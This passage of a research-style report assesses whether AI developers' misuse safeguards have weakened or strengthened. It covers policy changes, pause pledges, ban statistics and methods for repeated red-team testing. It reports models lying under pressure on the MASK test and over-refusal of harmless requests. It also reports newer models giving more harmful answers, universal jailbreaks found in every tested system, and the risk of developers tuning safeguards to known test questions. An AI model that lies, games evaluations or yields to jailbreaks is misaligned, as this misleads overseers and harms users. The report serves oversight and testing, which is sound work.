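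The timing also suggests that the safeguards had been weak for some time. The new "Edit Image" button took people to Grok's website, but most of the reported abuse came through the @Grok account, which had offered editing since spring. The trend and Musk's own posts brought in many more users, which could explain the fourteenfold increase in images even if the filters had not changed.

There is some evidence of decay too. Dupré cites an analysis in which more users began succeeding with requests for transparent clothing between December 20 and 22, before the button arrived. They might have found a new trick, or xAI might have relaxed a restriction after Musk's complaints. One of Gold's sources also questioned whether xAI was still using outside tools to detect child abuse images. Thorn, which makes one such tool, said it no longer worked directly with X. The staff losses could explain the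 slow response even if they did not create the original weakness.

Running the December requests through the May 2025 version of Grok would help show whether xAI let its safeguards decay. If the older version refused many more of them, it did. On present evidence, xAI's larger failure was launching a public image editor without adequate safeguards. Staff cuts probably made this worse, but their effect is unproven.

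### From banning military work to seeking it

Changes to written rules are much easier to track, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records them at nine developers. In July, seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public documents. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where 4.0 is an A, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, with 0.65.

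These grades summarise expert opinion and do not measure how much misuse gets through. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises developers that release their weights and let customers add their own controls. The index's record of changed policies is more useful than its grades because the record does not depend on how the panel weighs different risks.

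According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses but reversed course between 2024 and 2026. They now seek defence work, as xAI and Mistral already did. People disagree about whether this policy loosening was wrong, since a general ban can rule out translation and logistics as well as weapons. The change can also reduce reported misuse, as looser rules can on a platform, because some military requests no longer count as violations.

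Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. This is good evidence that developers don't always give up a rule when a large customer objects. The refusal risked more than the contract, because the Pentagon is also part of the government that regulates the company.

The same case shows that a rule may cover little even if it stays in place. Press reports linked Anthropic's model to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed about 120 children. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. A developer that doesn't know how a customer uses its model must largely trust that customer to follow the rules.

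### Four companies weaken their pledges to pause

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are commitments on how they will test for and respond to severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The original idea was a promise that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company would put specified safeguards in place or stop until it could.

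In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks such changes. The index's reviewers describe what remains as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. They also found that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had backed away from its own.

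One of the two reasons Anthropic's staff gave for the change was competition. Chief scientist Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Suppose a new model would cause $10 billion of expected harm, and a rival is 90% likely to release an equally dangerous one whatever Anthropic does. If either release alone would cause the full harm, a pause prevents only $1 billion of it. But if Anthropic's example made the rival only 50% likely to go ahead, the pause would prevent $5 billion. The reviewers fear that Anthropic's example will instead make rivals less likely to pause. They said that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because each company can now cite the others as a reason not to stop.

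Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less familiar reason. He said the old rule put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting the danger could force a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. His argument is still serious, because a strict rule can distort the tests that are supposed to trigger it. In this report's terms, he preferred loosening the rule openly to risking hidden decay.

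Instead of loosening the rule, Anthropic could have protected the tests by keeping the promise and letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the line. The index credits the current framework with outside reviews of compliance and of the company's risk reports, which is a step in that direction. Gallagher notes that two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

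California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher describes the separate document Anthropic wrote for this law as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding measures attached to them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

The frameworks have grown in other ways. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misaligned models and risks from using a model inside the company. Meta's identifies risks in more detail and has provisions on loss of control. A company can therefore examine more risks than before while promising less about how it will respond to them.

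### Did developers follow the promises they kept?

In three disputed cases, which Gallagher describes, the written commitment stayed in place and critics say that the company did not follow it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity capability "High", a first for an OpenAI model. Critics say that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model itself acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that the measures in place might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It added that it had no robust test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler read the text and found no ambiguity.

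OpenAI may well have intended this reading from the start. But it makes the safeguard depend on a test the company can't yet perform reliably, so the safeguard might never become mandatory. The index also criticises OpenAI for letting its leadership overrule its Safety Advisory Group. So when a rule is unclear, the people who want to release the model can make the final decision about what it means.

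**Gemini 3 Deep Think.** Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released a version of Deep Think, a slower reasoning mode, that scored 84.6% on an abstract reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the launch, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

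If Google did run the extra tests, users were no less safe, and its failure was to publish the results late. The first answer is harder to defend, because it implied that a much more capable system needed no new tests.

In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher replies that lying may be more dangerous in a coding agent, since it can take actions.

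A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but only a lying rate of 49% would satisfy the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance could move a score by about three percentage points either way, so a score this close to the limit is weak evidence that the model meets it. The index found that xAI had no procedure for deciding about release when a model breached a threshold. The Grok Code Fast 1 case is therefore better described as a safeguard that xAI wrote down but never built than as one that decayed.

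### Where safeguards have become stronger

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement and still released a model much better at hacking than its last one.

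Moonshot also published the model's weights. That makes this kind of safeguard more valuable, because restoring missing knowledge takes more work than removing refusals, though a determined group could still do it. The model has stronger safeguards than the one Moonshot could have released, but the total risk from Moonshot's models probably rose.

Anthropic has restricted access to its most capable models. Its Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. In June 2026, Anthropic released a version to the public, Fable 5, with added safeguards. It has kept the public and restricted versions separate since. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's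 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This probably loses Anthropic some sales.

The index also counts Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" among the industry's constructive efforts. Anthropic trains these filters from a written list of what to allow and what to block, so it can retrain them when the list changes. The panel judged the industry's efforts as a whole "entirely inadequate" for containing a system far more capable than people, but filters that couldn't contain such a system can still stop a great deal of ordinary misuse.

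OpenAI regularly publishes reports on the malicious operations it disrupts, such as the scam centre in Poipet, and Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans. These reports show that both companies investigate abuse and act on it, but like Meta's removal totals, they do not measure how much abuse the companies miss.

### Loosening, decay, never built or stronger?

The labels below follow the definitions used for platforms. They also include Anthropic's exemption of some business customers from its data retention rule.

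| Case | Best label | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's image editing, 2025 | Mostly a safeguard never built | An older version that refused the same requests |
| Grok's limits since January 2026 | Strengthening, from a low base | An independent audit that finds them ineffective |
| Military use | Policy loosening | Restored bans |
| Pledges to pause | Policy loosening | A new pledge that does not depend on rivals |
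| xAI's honesty limit | Safeguard never built | Records of releases that the limit stopped |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Possible enforcement decay | Drafts showing what OpenAI meant by the rule |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Possible enforcement decay, or late publication | Dated results of the extra tests |
| Anthropic's retention exemption | Announced cut in enforcement, perhaps temporary | Full monitoring under the new system |
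| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon | A limit kept under pressure, closest to strengthening | A later contract without the limits |
| Moonshot's training data | Strengthening | Cheap retraining that restores the lost skill |
| Restricted models, classifiers and threat reports | Strengthening | Tests showing that more misuse gets through |

GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think may be cases of decay, but each is a single release, and showing decay would require evidence that the company used to apply the same commitment more strictly.

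The table probably understates decay, because loosening a policy leaves a public document and raising an enforcement threshold usually doesn't. The most direct allegation of decay at a leading developer comes from the family of Adam Raine, who are suing OpenAI over his death. According to the Future of Life Institute, they allege that the company removed safeguards "over time". The case is about self-harm rather than misuse against others, and the allegation is one side's account. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, and those could show which safeguards OpenAI changed, when and why.

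## What can outsiders learn from published figures and repeated tests?

Few outsiders see a developer's internal records, but outsiders can study the figures that developers publish and run their own tests. The published figures cover millions of accounts but omit much of what a reader needs to interpret them. Testers know exactly what they requested each time, though a test may cover only a few hundred requests.

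### Anthropic's ban figures

Twice a year, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. In its July update, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans in six months, nearly eight times as many as in the six months before.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
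| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 3.5 |

The 11.4 million bans don't show that Anthropic is too strict or that abuse of Claude is out of control, because several things besides strictness can change the total. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), took the figures as evidence that Anthropic would rather punish thousands of innocent users than miss one offender. It also concluded that appealing is nearly pointless, but appeals also fail when the bans were right.

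Anthropic's published reasons for a ban have broadened. For late 2024, Anthropic (2025) gave violations of its Usage Policy as the only reason. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed violations of its consumer terms, its commercial terms and its policy on which countries may use its products. The total could therefore include a student in an unsupported country who asks Claude for help with an essay, as well as a fraudster. Anthropic may have banned such people earlier without mentioning it. The new wording can't explain the latest jump by itself, since it already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025.

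Bans can also rise because a service has more users, even if it enforces its rules exactly as before. Anthropic doesn't publish user numbers next to its bans, and an Anthropic help page gives only an upper limit for the EU, where Claude averaged "well below" 45 million monthly users in the six months to October 2025. Revenue is only a rough substitute for user numbers, because businesses provide most of it, whereas many of the banned accounts may have been free. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, revenue rose 14-fold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Bans rose 16.5-fold, so bans per dollar of revenue rose by only about 18%.

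The number of bans also depends on the number of attempts. If a fraudster's software opened 10 million accounts and Anthropic banned them all before they sent a message, bans would rise from 1.4 million to 11.4 million with no increase in misuse of the model. The appeals are weak evidence against this explanation. Abandoned bot accounts shouldn't appeal, so they would lower the number of appeals per 100 bans, but that number barely changed between late 2025 and early 2026. However, people who sell accounts in bulk could have automated their appeals too.

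The rise in successful appeals is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become more willing to admit them. If its appeal decisions were right, it wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in early 2026. If people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between the two.

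Comparing Anthropic's appeal reversal rate with those of other services doesn't show how accurate its decisions are. Online platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed over two years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. Many of those cases concerned a single post rather than a whole account. Anthropic's lower rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it rejects more valid appeals.

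### When the unit changes

A further problem with Anthropic's child-safety figures is that the detection methods and the unit of counting changed between periods. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic sent 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States (Anthropic, 2025). It found them by hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. In the next half-year it also used classifiers, and the count rose to 5,005 pieces. For early 2026 it counted "reports" instead of pieces of content, and published a total of 15,079.

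OpenAI sent 947 child exploitation reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The number of reports rose 79-fold while the amount of content rose 23-fold, so the measured increase depends heavily on which one is counted. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or item.

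Anthropic's count roughly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026 if each report covers about one piece of content, and rose about tenfold if each covers 3.4 pieces, as OpenAI's did in early 2024. Anthropic now splits the reports by method, which helps. Hash-matching produced 12,614 reports, and the newer classifier for previously unknown images produced only 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. These categories add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained.

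### Figures that would make the series informative

Anthropic could make its figures far more useful without revealing how its detection works.

| Missing figure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| New accounts and active accounts | Whether bans grew faster than use |
| Bans before an account's first message | How many bans hit automated sign-ups |
| Bans by reason and type of misuse | Whether fraud or, say, location drove a rise |
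| Violating requests, and how many the model refused | Whether more people tried or more succeeded |
| Time from an account's first violation to its ban | Whether enforcement became slower |
| A random sample of conversations, judged under one fixed policy | How much misuse gets through |
| A random sample of bans, rechecked by people | How many bans are mistakes, including those nobody appeals |
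| Earlier periods recounted after a change of definition | Whether a jump is real |

Anthropic has already produced something close to the conversation sample for one subject. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, in which about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. If that is a share of the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations. With a count that small, the true average for samples of that size could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12, so a later sample with ten violations would not be good evidence that misuse had doubled.

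The denominator also affects how rare misuse appears. About 0.51% of conversations were about elections or voting, so five violations would be roughly 0.4% of those. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that election conversations had passed 5% of the total by Election Day and concludes that misuse remained rare. If 0.4% of election conversations still broke the rules, misuse as a share of all conversations would have risen tenfold without any change in the safeguards. The October figure also counts requests, not answers, so it doesn't show how often Claude complied.

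Anthropic estimates in its stock market filing that 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This is far more than scammers' subscriptions could plausibly bring in, and it weakens the argument that AI developers lose little money by banning rule-breakers.

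Much of that revenue could come from large customers in unsupported countries, or from companies that train rival models on Claude's answers, rather than from fraud. Losing such customers costs Anthropic money whichever rule they broke, and the company warned investors that tighter enforcement could slow its growth. If Anthropic published the estimate every year and split it by rule, outsiders could see which rules cost the most revenue to enforce. But a fall in the estimate wouldn't prove progress, because it would also fall if the company stopped looking for violators.

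### What other developers publish

OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, has less on bans than Anthropic's. For the first half of 2026, it lists 794 government requests for user data and 126,597 child-safety reports covering 126,226 pieces of content, but no totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI sent about eight times as many child-safety reports as Anthropic, but it also has many more users, so the difference doesn't show which company has more abuse or finds a larger share of it.

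Ars Technica notes that Google publishes its reports to NCMEC without saying how many involve AI. Google's EU transparency report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its Gemini chatbot. Meta's integrity reports estimate how often people see violating content on Facebook, not what they ask an AI model to do. X said Grok's violations had fallen by about half but gave no starting number.

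EU rules may make comparison easier. Companies had to publish their first transparency reports in a uniform format by the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). OpenAI's report covers all of 2025, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only May to December 2025, and it leaves out the features of Claude.ai that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Anthropic also says that the EU's templates don't always suit a service like Claude.

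### How to build a repeated test

A tester who sends requests to a chatbot knows the number of attempts, which Anthropic's ban figures leave out. Repeating the test at regular intervals can then show whether the safeguards have changed.

The test needs a fixed core of requests that clearly break the developer's rules, on subjects such as fraud, harassment and malicious software. If the same requests get different results six months later, and the tester has scored the answers the same way, the service has probably changed. The test also needs a hidden set of requests, replaced each round with new ones of similar type and difficulty, because a developer could learn to block the core without improving anything else. Each harmful request should have a similar but harmless counterpart, such as a request to explain how a scam works so that an elderly relative can avoid it.

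The tester should use accounts with no special permissions on every channel through which people can reach the model. These may include the website, the phone app, the API and other companies' cloud services. Testing them all in the same week lets the tester tell a difference between channels from a change over time. Repeating the full test every three months, and a few dozen core requests every week, would help to date sudden changes.

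For each request, the tester records whether the model refused, gave a warning, helped in part or answered in full, along with any action against the account and how long that action took. The account records matter because a company can keep a well-trained model while its investigators fall behind. If the typical test account lasted three days before a ban in March and nine days in September, with requests sent at the same pace, account enforcement had slowed even if the model refused just as often.

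A banned account can't send any more requests, so the tester should spread the requests over many accounts and send them in random order. Otherwise, the last requests on the list will be missing whenever the developer acts quickly. In a 30-day round, for example, accounts still open at the end should be recorded as "not banned within 30 days" and kept in the results. The tester can then compare the median time to a ban, as long as the developer banned at least half the accounts.

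### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a safeguard fails on 2% of harmful requests in one round and 5% in the next. The number of independent attempts a tester needs in each round is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real change of this size. With 2% and 5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0671 ÷ 0.0009, or about 585. A slightly more exact version gives 588, so about 590 attempts per round is a sensible target. The tester would expect around 12 failures in the first round and 30 in the second.

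Smaller changes require much larger tests:

| Change in failure rate | Attempts needed per round |
|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | about 140 |
| 2% to 5% | about 590 |
| 2% to 3% | about 3,800 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Published tests are often smaller than this. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 chatbot responses to questions about American elections, or 400 per model. That is plenty for finding common errors, but two rounds of 400 would detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5% only about 64% of the time, and less often if the researchers looked at each state or type of question separately.

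The attempts also have to be independent. Sending 59 requests ten times each produces 590 answers, but a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. If n is the total number of answers, and each request gets m answers with a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample is n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With ten answers per request and a correlation of 0.5, the 590 answers give about as much information as 107 independent ones. Testers therefore learn more from writing new requests than from repeating a few.

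A tester who wants a reliable result for each of four channels needs about 590 attempts on each, or 2,360 per developer per round. Five developers would take 11,800 attempts. That gives 20 comparisons, so at the 5% level chance alone would produce about one false alarm per round. The tester should decide in advance which comparisons matter most and repeat any surprising result before announcing it.

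### What repeated tests have found

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) is the closest published example of a fixed test. Twenty-six red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half were text only and half combined text with images. The researchers sent the same prompts to four models and later to those models' successors. Human raters scored how harmful each answer was without knowing which model had produced it.

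The rate of harmful answers rose from under 3% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 to about 20% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 4–7% with OpenAI's GPT-4o to about 27% with GPT-5. The newer models also refused less often. Stricter raters are unlikely to explain the increases, because the rates for Mistral's models fell and those for Alibaba's hardly changed.

The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its summary gives overall increases of 10 points for Claude and 8 for GPT, much smaller than its detailed rates imply. The paper also describes GPT as having become safer on text prompts, but lists a rise from 4.3% to 26.2%. The test covered only single questions in American English, sent through APIs to models that the developers have since replaced. The results are a reason to repeat the test on current models, but they aren't good evidence of how those models behave.

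Tests of chatbots' election answers mostly measure accuracy, not misuse, but they show how changes in test conditions can make results hard to compare. States United's *AI and Elections* describes 497 responses from ChatGPT and Google AI in six states in autumn 2025, then 402 in three states in early 2026. In the later round, the researchers used a free ChatGPT account, a private Google session and a Google account whose browsing history suggested distrust of elections. These conditions are realistic, but because the states and accounts changed between rounds, a difference in results might not reflect a change in the chatbots.

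Chatbots can also change abruptly. In February 2026, between two rounds of a study, Google AI began answering election questions with only links, CyberScoop reports. Someone who tested it twice, months apart, would see that it had changed but not when. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found false claims in 18% of chatbots' answers in one round of its test and 35% in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. An increase in false claims doesn't show that chatbots have become more willing to help criminals.

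The choice of channel has caused repeated disputes. NPR reported in November 2026 that a test of seven chatbots the previous month, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, had found about a third of Claude's answers on how to vote to be wrong or outdated. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the website.

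Meta made a stronger version of this objection in 2024, when it called an election test run through APIs "meaningless", according to *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* by Proof News. VOA reports that Google also said Gemini might perform differently through its API than in its main product. The companies are right that an API test doesn't show what visitors to their own websites see. But many people use apps built on those APIs, and someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the channel with the weakest safeguards, so testers should publish the results for each channel separately.

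### A weaker safeguard or fewer wrongful refusals?

Ford and colleagues can't tell whether the newer GPT and Claude models had weaker safeguards or whether their developers had accepted some extra harm in return for fewer wrongful refusals. All their prompts were hostile, so they didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 models with published weights refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. On one set of requests, a small DeepSeek model refused 0.3% of the harmless ones but gave unsafe answers to 30% of the harmful ones. The rates were 0.8% and 0.2% for a small Qwen model, and 41% and 12% for Airavata, an Indian model. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was almost zero (−0.03), so a tester can't work out one from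 the other.

This is consistent with the trade-off described earlier for platforms, which comes from moving the threshold of a single classifier. Here the models differ, and some have better safeguards to begin with.

Suppose harmful answers rise from 2% to 5% between two rounds. If refusals of the harmless twins fall from 12% to 4% at the same time, the developer has probably relaxed the model for the sake of honest users. If they stay at 12%, the safeguard has become weaker with no benefit to honest users. Even in the first case, the change may do more harm than good, depending on how common each type of request is and how much harm the extra answers do. The results also can't show what the developer intended, though an announcement dated before the change would be good evidence.

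A scoring method can show changes that never happened. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026) examines 28,000 stored answers to harmless requests from models with added defences. Counting typical refusal words flagged 7,532 answers, but a more careful audit put the number of real refusals at about 138. The errors were concentrated in answers from certain defences, so the method distorted the comparison it was meant to support.

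AI judges are better at reading whole answers, but Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges disagreed substantially about which answers were harmful. Testers should keep every old answer so that, if they change the judge, they can rescore both rounds with the new one. People should also check a sample without knowing which round each answer came from.

### Rare and severe misuse

Outsiders can learn little about the worst cases from a random test. If a model fails on none of 590 requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200, at 95% confidence. (The usual shortcut for finding this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of requests.) Showing with the same confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in a million attempts would take about 3 million attempts without a failure.

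An average also understates the risk from a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. One success may be enough for someone seeking help with a biological weapon. It is therefore more useful to measure how much work an expert needs to break the safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found one in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

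This is the best published evidence that some safeguards have become much stronger. It compares two leading systems in one area of misuse, so it doesn't establish a trend for the whole industry. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that protection still varies between companies. The time needed to break a model's safeguards also depends on who tests them. An expert who has already broken several models may break the next one faster, which would hide some of the improvement.

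Developers' investigations reveal attacks that sampling ordinary requests wouldn't uncover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected members of the ShinyHunters crime group who stole an AI API key through one company's software suppliers and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Because the key belonged to a real customer, a test with new accounts wouldn't show how quickly Anthropic detects this kind of misuse. Another suspected member broke into a software company and took data from about 200 of its customers.

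Anthropic says that it publishes the most notable and novel cases it has found, which "aren't typical misuse". The number of cases depends on what investigators found and chose to publish, so a rise from one report to the next wouldn't show that attacks had increased. If Anthropic gave the dates of the first harmful request, the first alert and the ban in every case, outsiders could see whether detection was getting slower, at least for the attacks that Anthropic eventually caught.

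### Tracking the written rules

Software can track changes in the written rules by saving each policy daily and comparing the versions. ConductAtlas, one such tracker, covers 59 AI platforms and about 180 documents, which it divides into 9,467 provisions. Anyone can browse its archive for free.

A person still has to check the alerts. In October 2026, ConductAtlas gave a "medium" rating to an update that changed the date and some wording about payment details in the privacy policy of Cursor, a coding company. It gave the same rating when Cursor removed a statement that it did not sell or share personal data for certain kinds of advertising. ConductAtlas also reported that xAI had renamed itself "SpaceXSI" in its terms, probably a misreading of SpaceXAI. That update did contain a real change, which required users to settle disputes in Texas courts. ConductAtlas still listed its monitoring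 of Google DeepMind as pending, so the lack of an alert was not evidence that Google DeepMind's policies had stayed the same.

Even a very accurate tracker produces mostly false alarms, because developers rarely loosen their rules. If it checked 180 documents every day and wrongly flagged one check in 1,000, it would raise about 66 false alarms a year. If developers loosened an important misuse rule ten times in that year and the tracker caught every case, about one alert in eight would be real.

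Rearranged text is especially hard to judge. ConductAtlas noted that Anthropic had restructured its Usage Policy, effective November 12, and sorted the requirements into three categories. A word-by-word comparison would show hundreds of differences even if the policy still banned the same things. A better method is to keep a list of specific cases, such as a request to track a named person's movements, and have two people independently decide whether the old and new versions allow each one. They can then ignore wording changes that don't affect any case.

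### Gaming and the legal risk to testers

A developer that knows the test questions can prepare for them, much as Meta cleaned up the ads that regulators were likely to search for. If failures fall from 5% to 1% on the fixed core but stay at 5% on the hidden set, the developer has probably trained its safeguards on the core questions, deliberately or not.

Hidden requests are no longer hidden once the tester sends them, because the developer may store them. The tester should therefore use each request in only one round and then publish it so that others can check the scoring. New requests may be harder than the old ones, which would look like decay. The tester can guard against this by writing the requests for several rounds at once and assigning them to rounds at random.

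A developer might also recognise the testers' accounts and treat them more strictly. This would be harder if several groups ran the same test without coordinating their accounts. A result that only one well-known group gets would be suspicious.

Testers who send forbidden requests usually break the developer's terms, even when they are checking its safeguards, and Anthropic can close an account for a violation. A company may also sue, as xAI did over a user's sexualised images and Musk did over the Center for Countering Digital Hate's research. Creating sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, so outsiders can't test that safeguard by trying to make them, even with the company's permission. For other subjects, testers can choose requests whose answers would do little damage, such as a fraudulent email from an invented bank.

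European law gives researchers some rights to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but Anthropic says Claude had far fewer. A developer could publicly promise not to sue anyone who follows published testing rules and reports the results afterwards. Testers could then use ordinary accounts without identifying themselves first. This would be better than giving them written permission, because the developer would then know who they were and could treat their accounts differently. The developer could still ban the test accounts, since bans are part of what the test measures.

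## Which early signs lie inside an AI company, and who can see them?

Repeated tests can show that a safeguard has started to fail more often, but by then the decision that weakened it may be months old. Meta paused its China team months before rule-breaking ads climbed back towards their old level, so anyone who could read its internal papers would have had early warning. AI developers keep similar records, and a few outsiders have recently gained access to some of them.

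### Six warning signs and their AI counterparts

The table below lists six things that happened inside platforms and the nearest equivalent of each at an AI developer. The comparison is an inference, and no one has checked whether these signals predict misuse at AI companies. Most of the signals come from Meta, through documents that somebody chose to leak, and we don't know how often the same signals appeared at platforms where enforcement stayed strong.

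| At a platform | AI counterpart | Record that would show it | Innocent explanation | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on what enforcement may cost | A limit on the computing, delay, refusals or lost sales that safeguards may cause | Budgets and launch criteria | Every team has a budget | Call the limit a forecast |
| Softer treatment of large customers | Lower classifier coverage or shorter data retention for some customers | Contracts, exemption lists, coverage by customer type | Real privacy needs, or vetted security work | Count an account as covered when only the cheapest check runs |
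| A higher bar for action | A higher threshold for blocking requests or banning accounts | Dated settings, with a reason for each change | The company was banning too many honest users | Keep the threshold but retrain the classifier to give lower scores |
| Growing backlogs | More unreviewed alerts, and older ones | The log of the alert queue | A wave of attacks, or a new classifier that raises more alerts | Close old alerts automatically |
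| A successful team disbanded | Investigators, classifier engineers or monitoring computers moved to other work | Payroll, organisation charts, computing allocations | The team finished its work or joined a larger one | Keep the team's name but not its people |
| Growth staff consulted before bans | Sales staff who can delay a ban, or executives who overrule a safety objection | Approval logs and minutes | Sales staff may know that a customer is legitimate | Settle it in conversation and write nothing down |

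An auditor can catch some of these tricks. The auditor could detect lower scores by keeping a set of 1,000 confirmed violations and rescoring them every month. If 800 crossed the threshold in January and only 650 do in June, enforcement has become more lenient even though nobody changed the threshold.

Backlog figures also need careful interpretation, because a queue can shrink without staff reviewing more alerts. Suppose monitoring raises 1,000 alerts a day and staff can review 950. After 90 days, 4,500 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits almost five days. If the company then closes every alert older than two days, the queue shrinks to about 2,000, but 50 alerts a day still go unread. The auditor should therefore count alerts closed by a person separately from those closed by software.

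The next table ranks the signals by how early they appear and how hard they are to fake.

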